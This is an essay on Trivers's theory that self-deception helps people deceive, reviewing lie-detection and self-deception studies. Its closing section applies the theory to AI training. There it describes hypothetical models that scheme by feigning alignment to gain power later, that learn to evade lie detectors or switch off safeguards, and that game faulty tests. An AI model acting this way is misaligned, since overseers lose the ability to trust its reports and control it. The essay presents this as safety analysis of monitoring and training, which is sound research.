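Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, studied 75 adults in groups of five. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about topical issues such as nuclear power and media censorship, so the experimenters knew their real opinions. Each group then sat in a circle. Following instructions on a tablet, one person at a time argued for either their real opinion or a false one for 20 to 30 seconds, and the other four judged whether the speaker was lying. Each participant spoke 16 times, eight of them truthfully, and there were £50 prizes for the best speakers and the best judges.

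Participants also completed a standard self-deception scale, which asks how far they agree with statements such as "I am a completely rational person". If a self-deceptive personality made people harder to catch, listeners should have had more trouble telling high scorers' lies from their truths. High scorers were in fact slightly easier to catch (r = .13), but this could easily be due to chance. With 75 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.10 to .35, so a self-deceptive personality is unlikely to make people much harder to catch, but it might help a little.

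High scorers were also less believable, whether they were lying or telling the truth (r = .26), and they had less confidence in their own lies than low scorers did. This counts against von Hippel and Trivers's suggestion that self-deceivers gain by seeming more confident, but it is not strong evidence. Wright and colleagues correlated five personality measures with four measures of performance, and two of the twenty correlations looked significant, when about one would be expected to by chance.

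The more serious limitation is that the high scorers knew they were lying. Someone who has just written that she opposes nuclear power, and is then instructed on a tablet to argue for it, has no chance to come to believe what she is saying. The experiment therefore measures how well self-deceptive people tell conscious lies. A defender of Trivers might even expect them to do this poorly, because someone who usually believes his own false claims gets little practice at lying deliberately. Consistent with this, people in the study who considered lying more acceptable told lies that were harder to detect (r = −.25), which Wright and colleagues think may come from practice.

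Speakers also had little detection to escape, because listeners were right only 51.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of three percentage points between their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. Yet speakers took 5.5 seconds to start a lie, against 4.1 seconds for a truth, and they reported more guilt, anxiety and mental effort when lying. Those whose delays before lies and truths were more similar were somewhat harder to catch. A person who believed a false claim would presumably have no reason to hesitate over it, so self-deception could remove this cue, although listeners in this experiment made little use of it.

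### People who believe false memories

People recounting false memories are wrong but sincere. In an experiment described by Neuroscience News, 124 people watched videos of speakers recalling emotional events from adolescence, such as an animal attack or committing an assault. Some of the memories were false. Viewers recognised 61% of the false memories in general and 53% of those about crimes, neither better than chance. In a second study with 82 people, those who only heard the speaker recognised 32% of the false memories, those who only saw the speaker recognised 45%, and those who did both recognised 53%.

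This supports an assumption behind the hunter's payoffs, that a sincere speaker looks equally honest whether his claim is true or false. But the experiment did not include deliberate liars telling the same stories. Listeners have great difficulty detecting deliberate lies too, so their failure to spot false memories doesn't show that believing the story helped speakers avoid detection. The speakers were also not obviously deceiving themselves, since few people would welcome a memory of having committed an assault.

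### Students who overrate themselves

Supporters of the theory can most easily point to *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014). It studied students at the first tutorials of a university course in London, almost none of whom had known each other before arriving three weeks earlier. After the tutorials, 73 students privately predicted the grade and rank that they and each of their classmates would get for the next assignment, earning £1 for every prediction that was exactly right. The lecturer later marked the assignments without knowing whose they were.

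Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception as a student's prediction for himself minus his actual result, and deception as his classmates' median prediction for him minus that same result. Overconfident students tended to be overrated by their classmates, and underconfident students underrated. After controlling for actual results, the correlation between the two measures was .31 for grades and .42 for ranks. Six weeks later, when the students knew each other better, it was .40 and .47.

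Being overrated is different from escaping lie detection. The students predicted marks and were not asked whether a classmate was honest. As Wright and colleagues point out, the overconfident students were not lying. The study also had no comparison group of students who talked up their abilities while privately expecting a poor mark, so it cannot show whether such students would have been caught.

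The overconfidence may not have been self-deception. Both measures subtract the same actual result, and the analysis then controls for that result, so the correlation depends only on the two sets of predictions. It shows that classmates expected more of students who expected more of themselves. If a student speaks fluently in tutorials, he and his classmates might reasonably expect him to get a good mark. If he then writes weak essays, they will all have made the same honest mistake from the same evidence. In the first week, neither the students' own predictions nor their classmates' were related to the students' actual grades (r = .03 and −.01), which suggests that everyone was guessing. The measure also counts a student who wrongly expects to do badly as self-deceived, even though he would rather not believe that.

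Confidence can make people more persuasive. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave people partly random feedback on an intelligence test, so that some became more confident by luck. Interviewers then rated the more confident people as more likely to have done well. Confidence can have this effect without making lies harder to detect, because a confident manner can also impress a listener who never suspected a lie. The advantage disappeared when interviewers had first taken a short lie-detection tutorial, although Schwardmann and van der Weele had expected it to grow.

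### Whether people deceive themselves more when detection is likelier

If self-deception evolved to help people lie without being caught, and if it has drawbacks, people should use it mainly when deceiving someone who is good at detecting lies. Lu and Chang made this prediction in 2011. They reasoned that high-status people have more to lose from deception and are better able to detect it, so people should deceive themselves more when deceiving someone of higher status. Lu (2016), in *Adaptive Malleability of Memory*, gives the example of a low-status person who hides food, forgets where it is while a high-status person is looking for it, and remembers once that person has gone.

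In 2014 Lu and Chang published experiments comparing high-status listeners with listeners of equal status. When participants were instructed or induced to deceive a high-status person, they remembered fewer of the items they had studied while dealing with him than in a later test without him.

Lu then tried to find out which kind of memory was failing. In the first of two experiments, 152 students memorised 30 Chinese words, each made of two characters. They expected that someone (a teacher for some, a fellow student for others) would later ask them which words they had learned, and that they would have to conceal half of them. Before this meeting, which never took place, they saw the first character of each word. One group tried to recall the word they had studied. The other wrote down the first word that came to mind, then checked whether they had studied it.

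In the second experiment, 120 students learned which words to conceal before they knew anything about the listener. They then drew rigged lots, which assigned them either to evaluate the listener or to be evaluated by the listener. The table shows the percentage of words students remembered in each experiment.

| Test | High-status listener: words to conceal | High-status listener: other words | Lower-status listener: words to conceal | Lower-status listener: other words |
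|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first word to come to mind | 21% | 32% | 28% | 29% |
| First experiment, deliberate recall | 36% | 35% | 36% | 38% |
| Second experiment, first word to come to mind | 18% | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| Second experiment, deliberate recall | 35% | 36% | 42% | 40% |

Students who had to conceal words from a high-status listener thought of those words less often unprompted, but could recall them as well as any others when they tried. Lu interprets this as self-deception, in which the speaker honestly tries to remember while an automatic process holds the information back.

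The result for deliberate recall makes that hard to accept. The listener was going to ask which words the student had learned, and a student who tries to answer will remember the words she is supposed to hide. She would then have to lie knowingly and show whatever cues that produces. At most, the experiments show that the truth is less likely to slip out unprompted. That could help a liar, but it isn't the false belief that Trivers's theory requires. Some students may also have withheld the words on purpose, since anyone writing down the first word that comes to mind can easily substitute another. Lu acknowledges that the experiments could not verify that self-deception occurred.

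Another laboratory has repeated the memory effect. In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report a similar experiment with 100 students at Hunan Normal University. Students who expected to deceive a teacher spontaneously recalled an average of 5.4 of the words they had to conceal, while those who expected to deceive a student recalled 7.4. Deliberate recall again did not differ between the groups. The experimenters then called off the deception and tested everyone on a second set of the words. Spontaneous recall improved by about three words among students who had been preparing to deceive a teacher and hardly at all among the rest, as expected if the loss was temporary.

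Jian and colleagues also tested whether self-deception saves mental effort, which would remove one source of cues. In another experiment, some students could see the answers while taking a short quiz. They then predicted very high scores for themselves on a second quiz without answers, as if ability had earned them their first score. They reported a mental load of 34 out of 100. Students in a deception group, who could see the answers and then marked their own second quiz after being assured that nobody would check, reported 62. But marking a quiz also takes effort, so the difference may not come from lying. The memory experiment's evidence on load is unclear because the article gives a lower score for students preparing to deceive a teacher but describes their load as greater.

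These experiments come closer than any others to testing whether self-deception depends on how well the listener detects lies, but they vary the listener's status, which affects more than detection. A teacher may be better at noticing lies, and can also punish them more severely. Self-deception beats lying when (q − f)(B + C) > K, and a high-status listener could raise both the hit rate q and the penalty C, either of which would favour self-deception. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the listener the same and telling some participants that she had proved excellent at catching liars and others that she had done no better than chance.

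Status may affect self-deception even when there is nobody to deceive. In *The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception*, Ren, Zhong and colleagues (2018) had 64 students recall a time when they had high or low status, then take a quiz with visible answers and predict their score on the next one. Students with poor self-control overestimated their scores more than those with good self-control, but only after recalling low status. No listener was involved, so feeling inferior apparently changes people's self-assessments for reasons unrelated to getting caught. Something similar could have contributed to the teacher's effect.

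No one in the memory experiments went on to deceive a listener. So even if the students forgot in response to the threat of detection, nobody knows whether forgetting would have made them more convincing.

### Whether self-deceivers are worse at catching others

Humphrey (2011), in *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, argues that von Hippel and Trivers overlooked a disadvantage that self-deceivers face as listeners. People who are blind to their own deceit are likely to lose insight into deceit by others. For example, a man who has never noticed himself exaggerating to impress his friends may not recognise it when a salesman does the same to him.

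Fridland objected that people who are good at detecting lies should seldom deceive themselves. Humphrey reverses the cause and effect, suggesting that self-deception makes people worse at detecting lies. Either way, self-deceptive people should be worse at it.

Lamba and Nityananda looked for such a cost in their students. They used how much each student overestimated classmates' results as a measure of how easily that student was deceived. In the first week, overconfident students also tended to overestimate their classmates' grades (r = .30). The correlation for ranks was .07 and not significant, and by week six both correlations had fallen to about zero.

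The correlation appeared for grades but not for ranks, which suggests an explanation that doesn't involve deceit. A student who thinks the lecturer marks generously will predict high grades for everyone, including himself, and so will appear both self-deceived and easily fooled. He can't make this mistake with ranks, because moving one person up means moving someone else down. The correlation also disappeared after students had spent longer on the course. Moreover, overestimating a classmate who has told no lies is a poor measure of gullibility.

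Wright and colleagues provide a better test, because their listeners judged real lies. Participants who scored higher on the self-deception scale were slightly worse at telling lies from truths (r = −.20). Humphrey and Fridland predict this direction, but the result was not statistically significant, and the true correlation could plausibly be anything from −.41 to .03. The same experiment offers some support for the proverb in Humphrey's title, because people whose lies were harder to detect also tended to be better at detecting other people's lies (r = .47). Thinking that lying is acceptable was unrelated to skill at detecting it.

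If Humphrey is right, the lost insight adds to K, the harm done by the false belief. How much it adds depends on how good people are at detecting lies. An ordinary listener who lost all her skill would lose only her eight-point gap, so the added harm should be small if the laboratory results are a good guide. If people are as good at detecting lies as von Hippel and Trivers believe, sincerity protects a speaker more, but a self-deceiver also loses more as a listener. A trader who sells one horse a year and buys ten could then lose more from self-deception than he gains.

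## Benefits of self-deception that need no lie detector

If people detect lies too poorly for escaping detection to explain self-deception, self-deception may have other benefits, or it may be a side effect of how people think. Von Hippel and Trivers proposed three benefits besides escaping detection: less mental effort, lighter punishment and greater confidence. To see which of these depend on detection, we can consider a listener who cannot read sincerity, so that her hit rate equals her false-alarm rate and q − f in the hunter's payoffs is zero. Any harm from the false belief then leaves the hunter worse off than a lie would, unless one of the other benefits outweighs it.

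### Mental effort

The effort of lying can make a liar hesitate or contradict himself, which harms him only if someone notices. It also takes up attention he could use for something else, even when the listener suspects nothing. Part of the benefit of avoiding this effort through self-deception therefore doesn't depend on lie detection.

Self-deception seems to save little mental effort on a single lie. Speakers in Wright and colleagues' study took 1.4 seconds longer to start a lie than a truth. Jian and colleagues' quiz experiment suggested a larger saving, though its groups did different tasks. Its self-deceivers still reported slightly more mental load than students who had never seen any answers (34 versus 29 out of 100).

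A lie takes more work if someone has to keep it up for years, because he must remember what he told to whom. Believing the lie would spare him that work every time the subject came up. But he could also reduce the work by telling a simpler lie, practising it or saying as little as possible, without acquiring a false belief that distorts his other decisions.

### Lighter punishment

People seem to punish deliberate deceit more than honest error. Researchers on trust distinguish failures of competence, such as an accountant's slip in a tax return, from failures of integrity, such as falsifying the return. *Denial and Empathy*, an article on repairing trust at work, cites evidence that trust falls further after a failure of integrity. According to *Is Trust for Sale?*, apologies work best after a failure of competence. Excuses and denials work best after a failure of integrity, but they are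 very risky if the person's guilt later comes out. This favours a self-deceiver, who can honestly deny any intent to deceive and then apologise for his mistake.

Scientists' careers offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Azoulay et al. (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than lesser-known colleagues after retractions for fraud or misconduct, but about the same penalty after retractions for honest mistakes. Intent therefore seems to matter, at least for people with a reputation to lose, though comparing eminent and obscure scientists does not show how much more fraud harms a career than error does.

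An exposed liar can also claim he made an honest mistake. If nobody can tell whether he is sincere, this excuse will work as often for him as for a self-deceiver, so he gains nothing by believing his own story. Self-deception makes the excuse more likely to work only if there is evidence of what the speaker knew besides his manner. For example, hiding his cousin's arrow suggests that a hunter was lying, while inviting the neighbour to confirm his story suggests that he believed it.

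The hunter's payoffs show how much this could be worth. Let e be the share of false claims that people first believe and later expose, and let g be how much more often they accept a self-deceiver's plea of honest mistake than a liar's. If a successful plea spares the speaker the whole penalty C, and listeners cannot read sincerity when they first hear the claim, self-deception beats lying when

e × g × C > K.

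Suppose that half of all false claims are discovered in this way and C is 5. If people judge the plea by the speaker's manner, with an ordinary listener's eight-point gap, self-deception saves 0.5 × 0.08 × 5 = 0.2. If evidence about what the speaker knew raises the gap to 60 points, it saves 1.5. Unlike punishment based on manner, a harsher penalty of this kind can favour self-deception over lying without harming honest speakers. It also makes honesty more attractive, since some of the self-deceiver's pleas will fail.

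Self-deceivers may not get the full leniency that people show to innocent mistakes. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money he and a passive receiver will get. The dictator could choose not to find out how his decision would affect the receiver, and a third person could then punish him. When the result was unfair, punishers were easier on dictators who had stayed ignorant than on those who had found out. When the result was fair, they punished the ignorant dictators more, so they also objected to the ignorance itself.

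Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, review similar findings. People blame someone who avoided the facts less than someone who knew them, but more than someone who had no reason to suspect anything. Kirfel and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Refusing to look suggests that the person already suspected the truth.
- It suggests that knowing would not have stopped him. In one study, participants thought a chief executive was more likely to have launched a harmful product anyway if he had chosen not to learn about the harm.
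- It suggests that he cares little about other people.

The judges in these experiments knew that the person had declined the information. In everyday life, hardly anyone sees a smoker skip an article or a driver forget a near miss, so a self-deceiver may well pass for someone who made an innocent mistake. The studies also concern harmful actions rather than false statements, so they only indirectly support the idea of lighter punishment for self-deceivers.

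### Confidence

Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that the self-deception in their experiment was enough to raise a person's expected earnings from the interview by 20%. This benefit comes from how confident the candidate appears. If the interviewer cannot read sincerity, a candidate who privately doubts himself can get the same benefit by acting as confident as one who overrates himself, and he still knows which tasks are beyond him. Overrating himself helps only if he finds confidence hard to fake or dislikes faking it. Such difficulty or reluctance may be common, since participants who had become more confident also claimed more confidence to the interviewer.

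### Self-deception as a by-product

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in a 2011 commentary on von Hippel and Trivers that the biases they describe did not evolve for self-deception. He attributed these biases to people's tendency to think well of themselves, their habit of looking for reasons that support what they already believe, and their lack of access to much of their own minds. For example, a man who considers himself a good driver will easily find evidence for it, whether or not he ever tells anyone.

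Mercier also thought that self-deception would often make communication worse. Biased beliefs can make a speaker's messages harder to accept, and a lie can do more damage to a relationship if the liar believes it. Someone who breaks a borrowed tool and lies that the owner broke it can back down when the owner presses him. If he believes the lie, he may keep accusing the owner until they stop speaking to each other.

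Self-deception is common, but that does not show that it is an adaptation. Van Leeuwen's *Spandrels of Self-Deception* describes how easily people can take a trait's being common as a sign that selection favoured it, and then look only for its benefit. In biology, a spandrel is a trait that arises as a side effect of others. The by-product account still has to explain why selection has not removed a harmful side effect. Mercier's version could do so if the habits of reasoning that produce self-deception are useful for other things.

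### Benefits to the self-deceiver alone

Many psychologists hold that flattering beliefs are useful in themselves because they make people happier or more willing to attempt difficult things. Pinker complains that this view stretches Trivers's theory, and that von Hippel and Trivers occasionally stretch it in the same way. He first objects that most such cases are ordinary bias. For instance, he asks whether there is any evidence that the brains of people with an inflated idea of their own looks also store an accurate version and suppress it.

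Pinker's second objection applies his rigged-thermometer argument to motivation. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying at those odds. A person who acts only when he thinks his chances are above 50% would try it if he were deluded into seeing a 70% chance. He would do equally well with an accurate estimate and a rule to act whenever the chance exceeds 30%, and he could also use the accurate estimate for other decisions, such as how much to save in case he fails. Happiness does not explain self-deception any better. Van Leeuwen notes that pain exists for biological reasons, so feeling content with a false belief seems likely to reduce fitness in the long run.

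Defenders could reply that evolution works with whatever variations arise, and that raising a person's hopes may have been easier than changing their rule for taking risks. Pinker expects this reply and calls it a just-so story, because one could use it to excuse any feature of the mind. People can still deceive themselves when they have nobody to persuade, as Ren and colleagues' students did when they overestimated their scores. Pinker's argument means that such cases need an explanation other than their effect on morale, and Mercier's by-products are one candidate.

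### Persuading oneself of one's own goodness

In another of the 2011 commentaries, Ryan McKay, Danica Mijović-Prelec and Dražen Prelec proposed that the audience for self-deception is often the self-deceiver. In their account of self-signalling, people are unsure what kind of person they are and judge it partly from what they do and say. A man who doubts his generosity may announce that money means nothing to him because hearing himself say it reassures him.

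This could explain two features of self-deception that Trivers's theory handles less well. Some self-deceivers repeat their claims almost as a ritual, long after any listener could need persuading, and many don't seem fully to believe what they say. McKay and colleagues also criticised von Hippel and Trivers for ignoring the moral discomfort of deceiving people, and for not asking whether listeners find self-deceptive speech credible. A man who keeps insisting on his generosity may make his friends more suspicious. An observer who hears only his words cannot tell whether he is deceiving himself or knows he is mean and is lying.

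### Not caring about the truth

Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, considers Trivers's idea plausible but argues that many psychological findings oppose it, and that researchers should test it directly because it has so many implications. He also offers an evolutionary alternative, that people deceive others well by not caring what is true. He cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, which contrasts the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, with the speaker who pays no attention to it.

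Suppose a horse dealer tells every buyer that the animal is sound, without ever examining its legs. He has no hidden knowledge to give away and no second version of the facts to keep in mind, so he gets the first two benefits that von Hippel and Trivers claimed for self-deception. He also avoids much of the harm of a false belief, since he can still examine a horse before buying it for himself. Strictly, he is neither lying nor sincere, because he has no belief either way about whether the horse is sound.

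Indifference is close to self-deception. The dealer fits Dunning's description if he never looks because the answer wouldn't interest him, but if he avoids looking because he suspects a lame leg and would rather not know, he is deceiving himself in the same broad sense as the smoker who skips the article. The findings on wilful ignorance suggest that an angry buyer would blame this second kind of dealer less than one who knew about the leg, but more than one whom the previous owner had fooled.

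### What each account predicts if detection improves

The accounts predict different responses from people who learn that their listeners have become much better at telling whether speakers believe what they say.

| Purpose or cause of self-deception | Expected effect of better belief-reading |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the cues to lying | More self-deception, because conscious liars get caught more often |
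| Saving mental effort | Little change, unless the detector works by making lies harder to tell |
| Lighter punishment | More self-deception, if the detector also tests pleas of honest mistake |
| Confidence | More self-deception, if the detector exposes feigned confidence |
| By-product of reasoning | No change |
| Happiness or motivation | No change |
| Self-signalling | Little change, though the detector may catch people who only half believe their claims |
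| Indifference to truth | More indifference instead of more self-deception, if the detector looks for hidden knowledge |

Dunning's account depends on what the detector measures. The dealer passes a test for signs that he is hiding something but fails a test of whether he believes the horse is sound, because he has no opinion. Only an honest examination of the horse or a sincere false belief would help him with the second test.

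The little evidence available is mixed. Lu and Chang's students remembered less of what they had to hide when the listener had high status, which fits whether self-deception helps by avoiding cues to lying or by reducing punishment. The result for confidence is evidence against a benefit that needs no lie detector, since confidence lost its advantage after Schwardmann and van der Weele's lie-detection tutorial. But actual performance also mattered more after the tutorial, so it may have worked more like a fact check, leading interviewers to look for evidence of ability instead of signs of sincerity.

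The predictions concern people who adjust their behaviour within their own lifetimes. Over many generations, the accounts would be much harder to tell apart. If accurate belief-readers became and stayed common, selection would favour any inherited tendency that made speakers believe falsehoods that benefited them, as long as it did them less harm than getting caught. The tendency would spread whether it had begun as a side effect of reasoning or as a way of keeping up one's spirits.

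## What better lie detection would select for in AI systems

People would take many generations to evolve in response to accurate belief-reading detectors, but AI training could respond within days. A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers that produces text, and developers train it partly by reward. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If developers lower the score whenever a lie detector flags an answer, training will strengthen whatever avoids the flag, which could be honesty, a better-hidden lie or a sincere mistake.

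Developers worry most about lies that conceal scheming, in which an AI system pretends during training to be aligned (to pursue the goals its developers intend) so that it can gain power later. A schemer would have to lie if someone asked about its goals, so a good lie detector should expose it. To apply Trivers's theory here, we need to define belief for a model. In this report, a model believes something if it represents it internally as true and relies on it in its answers and actions.

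### Two uses of Trivers's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks uses Trivers to argue that checking an AI's honesty is not enough. An AI could pass tests of its behaviour and then behave badly after its release, just as Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only during official tests. One remedy would be to read the AI's beliefs and make sure it reports them accurately, so that people could ask about its plans. Hendrycks argues that even if this worked, an AI that believed a dangerous plan was safe would have no reason to report it, and its controllers would be unlikely to stop it.

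This example shows a limit of honesty checks, but it doesn't depend on Trivers's theory, because an AI could also misjudge a plan out of ordinary ignorance. The theory supports the further claim that competition will favour AIs with flattering beliefs about themselves. Hendrycks expects people to shut down AIs that look dangerous and companies to copy successful designs. A trait that makes an AI look harmless should therefore spread over many generations of systems.

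The argument also appears in discussions of scheming, applied to the training of a single model. AI systems will probably face closer scrutiny for lies than people do, especially if tools can read a network's internal activity. Training against such a tool could favour a model that sincerely believes that it is aligned and that it would never betray its users, even if both beliefs are false. On this view, developers should use lie detectors to test models but not to train them.

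A model that sincerely misjudges itself in this way is not a schemer. A schemer behaves well to gain power later, so some process in its network must keep track of that aim and look for opportunities. A model with no such process left is not scheming. Trivers's picture of a mind with two stores suggests an intermediate case, in which the part of the network that answers questions about the model's goals holds a false belief about them while another part still seeks power. That model is scheming, and a detector that examined only the first part would miss it.

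A model can do harm without scheming. Suppose a model that manages a company's computers believes it respects the security rules, but has learned in training to switch off any safeguard that slows its work. It will switch them off whether or not it knows it has this tendency. Unlike a schemer, it has no reason to hide its actions, and it might stop once someone points out the problem. But asking the model about its intentions won't reveal the problem. *When is misalignment just a bug* similarly separates misalignment that resembles a software bug from strategic deception.

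### Why the same conduct can come from different motives

The behavioural selection model is a way of predicting which motives training will produce. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many patterns of computation, which gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns a high score. One can predict which patterns will come to dominate by asking which would lead to the rewarded behaviour.

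Suppose developers reward a programming AI for code that passes a set of automatic tests. Any of these motives could lead it to write such code:

- It wants to give users the program they need.
- It wants a high score for its own sake.
- It wants to get through training and gain power later.
- It has a collection of narrow habits that happen to suit the training tasks.

If the tests are accurate, all four motives can produce the same code and earn the same score. The differences appear after release, when there may be no score to pursue or a schemer may see an opportunity to act. If some of the tests are faulty, the first motive is at a disadvantage, because code that does what users need will sometimes fail a faulty test.

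AIs with different beliefs can also behave the same way. Suppose a faulty test rewards an AI for writing the expected answer into its code instead of calculating it. Training might raise the AI's score by making it care less about what its developers want, or by making it believe they want the answer written in. An AI with the false belief might stop if someone corrected it, while one that had stopped caring would not.

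A lie detector that reads an AI's beliefs gives an advantage to an AI that falsely believes it did what its developers wanted. If developers ask about this and penalise detected lies, an AI that no longer cares what they wanted must either admit that it didn't do it or risk a penalty, while the mistaken AI can sincerely say that it did. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that reward training can lead models to write plausible justifications for breaking later instructions. Such reasoning could mislead a monitor even if it faithfully recorded how the model reached its answer.

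The behavioural selection model does not show that training will take this route, because what a network learns also depends on what it has already learned, which behaviours it happens to try, and which patterns it can represent most simply.

### Reading beliefs and checking conduct

The AI company Anthropic notes that it is easier to verify that a model's statement is false than that the model knows it is false. To find out what a model believes, Anthropic's researchers ask it a question neutrally, then ask again under pressure, for example with a threat. If the second answer contradicts the first, they treat it as a possible lie. A model with a sincere false belief could pass this test by giving the same wrong answer both times.

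*Misalignment classifiers* points out that one AI might fail a test of dangerous abilities by accident and another on purpose, and that people may not be able to tell which is which from a record of their answers.

A detector that checks facts avoids this difficulty. For example, if a model reports that it left the safeguards on, the computer's logs may show that it switched them off. If developers penalise all false reports rather than only detected lies, they discourage sincere mistakes as well as lies.

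*When should we train against a scheming monitor* offers a simple model of how penalties change the mixture of AIs that training produces. It divides them into aligned models, schemers that a monitor can detect and schemers that it can't. In its example, the shares are roughly 30%, 60% and 10%. Removing the detectable schemers raises the aligned share to 75%, but it also raises the share of undetectable schemers from 10% to 25%. To keep that share from growing, training must multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by at least

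1 + (share of detectable schemers) / (share of aligned models),

which here is 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. The ratio then rises from 3:1 to 9:1, and undetectable schemers remain at 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to sincere error, because a detector that reads beliefs misses that too. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 models, 30 are aligned, 60 lie about being aligned, and 10 sincerely but wrongly believe they are aligned. The detector catches every liar and never flags a sincere model. The table shows what the developer might end up with.

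| What happens | Aligned | Sincerely mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discards all liars | 75% | 25% |
| Training makes all liars aligned | 90% | 10% |
| Training makes all liars believe their own claims | 30% | 70% |
| Developer discards all liars, and checks on conduct remove 80% of mistaken models | 94% | 6% |
| Training makes all liars believe their own claims, and checks on conduct remove 80% of mistaken models | 68% | 32% |

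Training against a perfect belief-reading detector could therefore produce mostly aligned models or mostly models that wrongly believe they are aligned, and the detector would pass both kinds. Checking models' behaviour raises the share of aligned ones in either case, but these checks cover only the situations that developers examine. A model's claim that it would never abuse great power is hard to check before it has any. But developers have an advantage over the hunter's neighbours, since they can put many copies of a model through invented situations and record everything the copies do.

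### How AI training differs from evolution

Natural selection changes a population because some individuals leave more offspring than others, and new traits come from random mutations. Gradient descent changes a single network by calculating which small adjustments would improve its score. If a series of such adjustments leads from lying to sincere error, gradient descent can produce a self-deceived model without one first appearing by chance, but a similar series might lead to honesty instead.

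Competition among many AIs over many generations would be more like natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each design gets. An AI may differ greatly from its predecessor, so success need not increase from one generation to the next. Harris proves that success still approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of copies of itself.

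Harris finds that selection will favour both ability and deception if misleading human evaluators makes an AI more successful than its ability alone would. The result does not depend on whether the AI believes what it tells the evaluators, so it applies to self-deception as well as lying. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective performance instead of human judgement. This is a form of fact-checking, and it works only for qualities that someone can measure objectively.

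Selection can also favour alignment. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), serving people slows an AI's replication in the model, but alignment still spreads if people give aligned AIs enough extra reward to make up for this. If people can't direct rewards to aligned AIs, selection in the model never favours alignment. People who judged only sincerity would reward an AI that wrongly believed it was aligned as much as one that was, so they would also need to check conduct. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found that its simulation improved all three of its measures, including the share of deceptive beliefs, only when it combined better evaluators with tests that adapted.

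Reward may affect beliefs differently in people and in language models. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, so that prediction errors correct beliefs while rewards change desires. Language models lack this separation, so training can directly alter the internal activity that a detector reads. If Byrnes is right, Trivers's outcome could be easier to produce in a language model than in a person. Byrnes accepts that people still have indirect ways around the separation. For example, a smoker can skip an article about lung disease to avoid evidence that would correct his belief.

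However, training may not change beliefs so readily. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), standard fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs. A model trained against a lie detector might then, like a practised liar, still know the truth and merely stop showing the signs the detector picks up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, warned in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Whether training produces concealment or sincere error depends on which one gradient descent can reach more easily.

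It also depends on how much a false belief lowers the score, which corresponds to K in the hunter's payoffs. A man who overrates his courage may die on a hunt, but a model that wrongly believes it would never switch off a safeguard loses no score in training unless a task tests that belief. K can therefore be close to zero during training, though the false belief may harm users later.

False beliefs that affect many tasks are harder to maintain. *Truth and Advantage* argues that an AI trained to avoid a truth will probably encounter evidence of that truth once it is in use. For example, developers might train an AI not to consider the shape of the Earth, but the AI could still work it out with trigonometry or a telescope. A capable model might also discover its real tendencies by studying records of its own behaviour. It could then report them or begin to hide them, so a model that is sincere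 during training may not stay sincere afterwards.

Trivers's argument starts with a speaker who knows he is lying, and that may not describe current language models well. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) asked a model to infer the writer's gender from each of 400 blog posts, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They then compared training it on its correct reasoning with training it on its incorrect reasoning. On unrelated tests, such as questions about censorship in China, the two usually had nearly identical effects. They also trained the model on 34 persuasive wrong answers. A tool that read the model's internal activity could recover the right answer in 74% of those cases, but even then dishonesty spread only weakly.

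Africa and Pfau suggest that a general tendency to deceive may require an AI to keep information private and conceal it successfully over time. If current models lack that tendency, self-deception has less conscious deceit to replace. But the experiments used short tasks, and AI systems that work independently for long periods might have opportunities for concealment that these models didn't.

### Whether to keep lie detectors out of training

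Natural selection acts on every liar who suffers for being caught, but developers can choose whether a detector's results affect training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on what their tools show about how the model produced it, because the model will otherwise learn to defeat the tools that people need to discover misbehaviour.

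*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) explains why using a detector to test models is safer than using it to train them. Suppose that 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones will pass. A developer who tries methods at random and discards every model that fails therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. If the developer instead trains models to pass a test that is easy to get around, misaligned models will probably learn to pass it, and the chance will stay near 10%.

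Discarding the models that fail is expensive, since only 18 in 100 pass. It also helps little when aligned models are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Developers also use test results to choose what to try next, so they select to some extent for models that pass, even if they keep the test out of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can still make a model's written reasoning look safer than it is.

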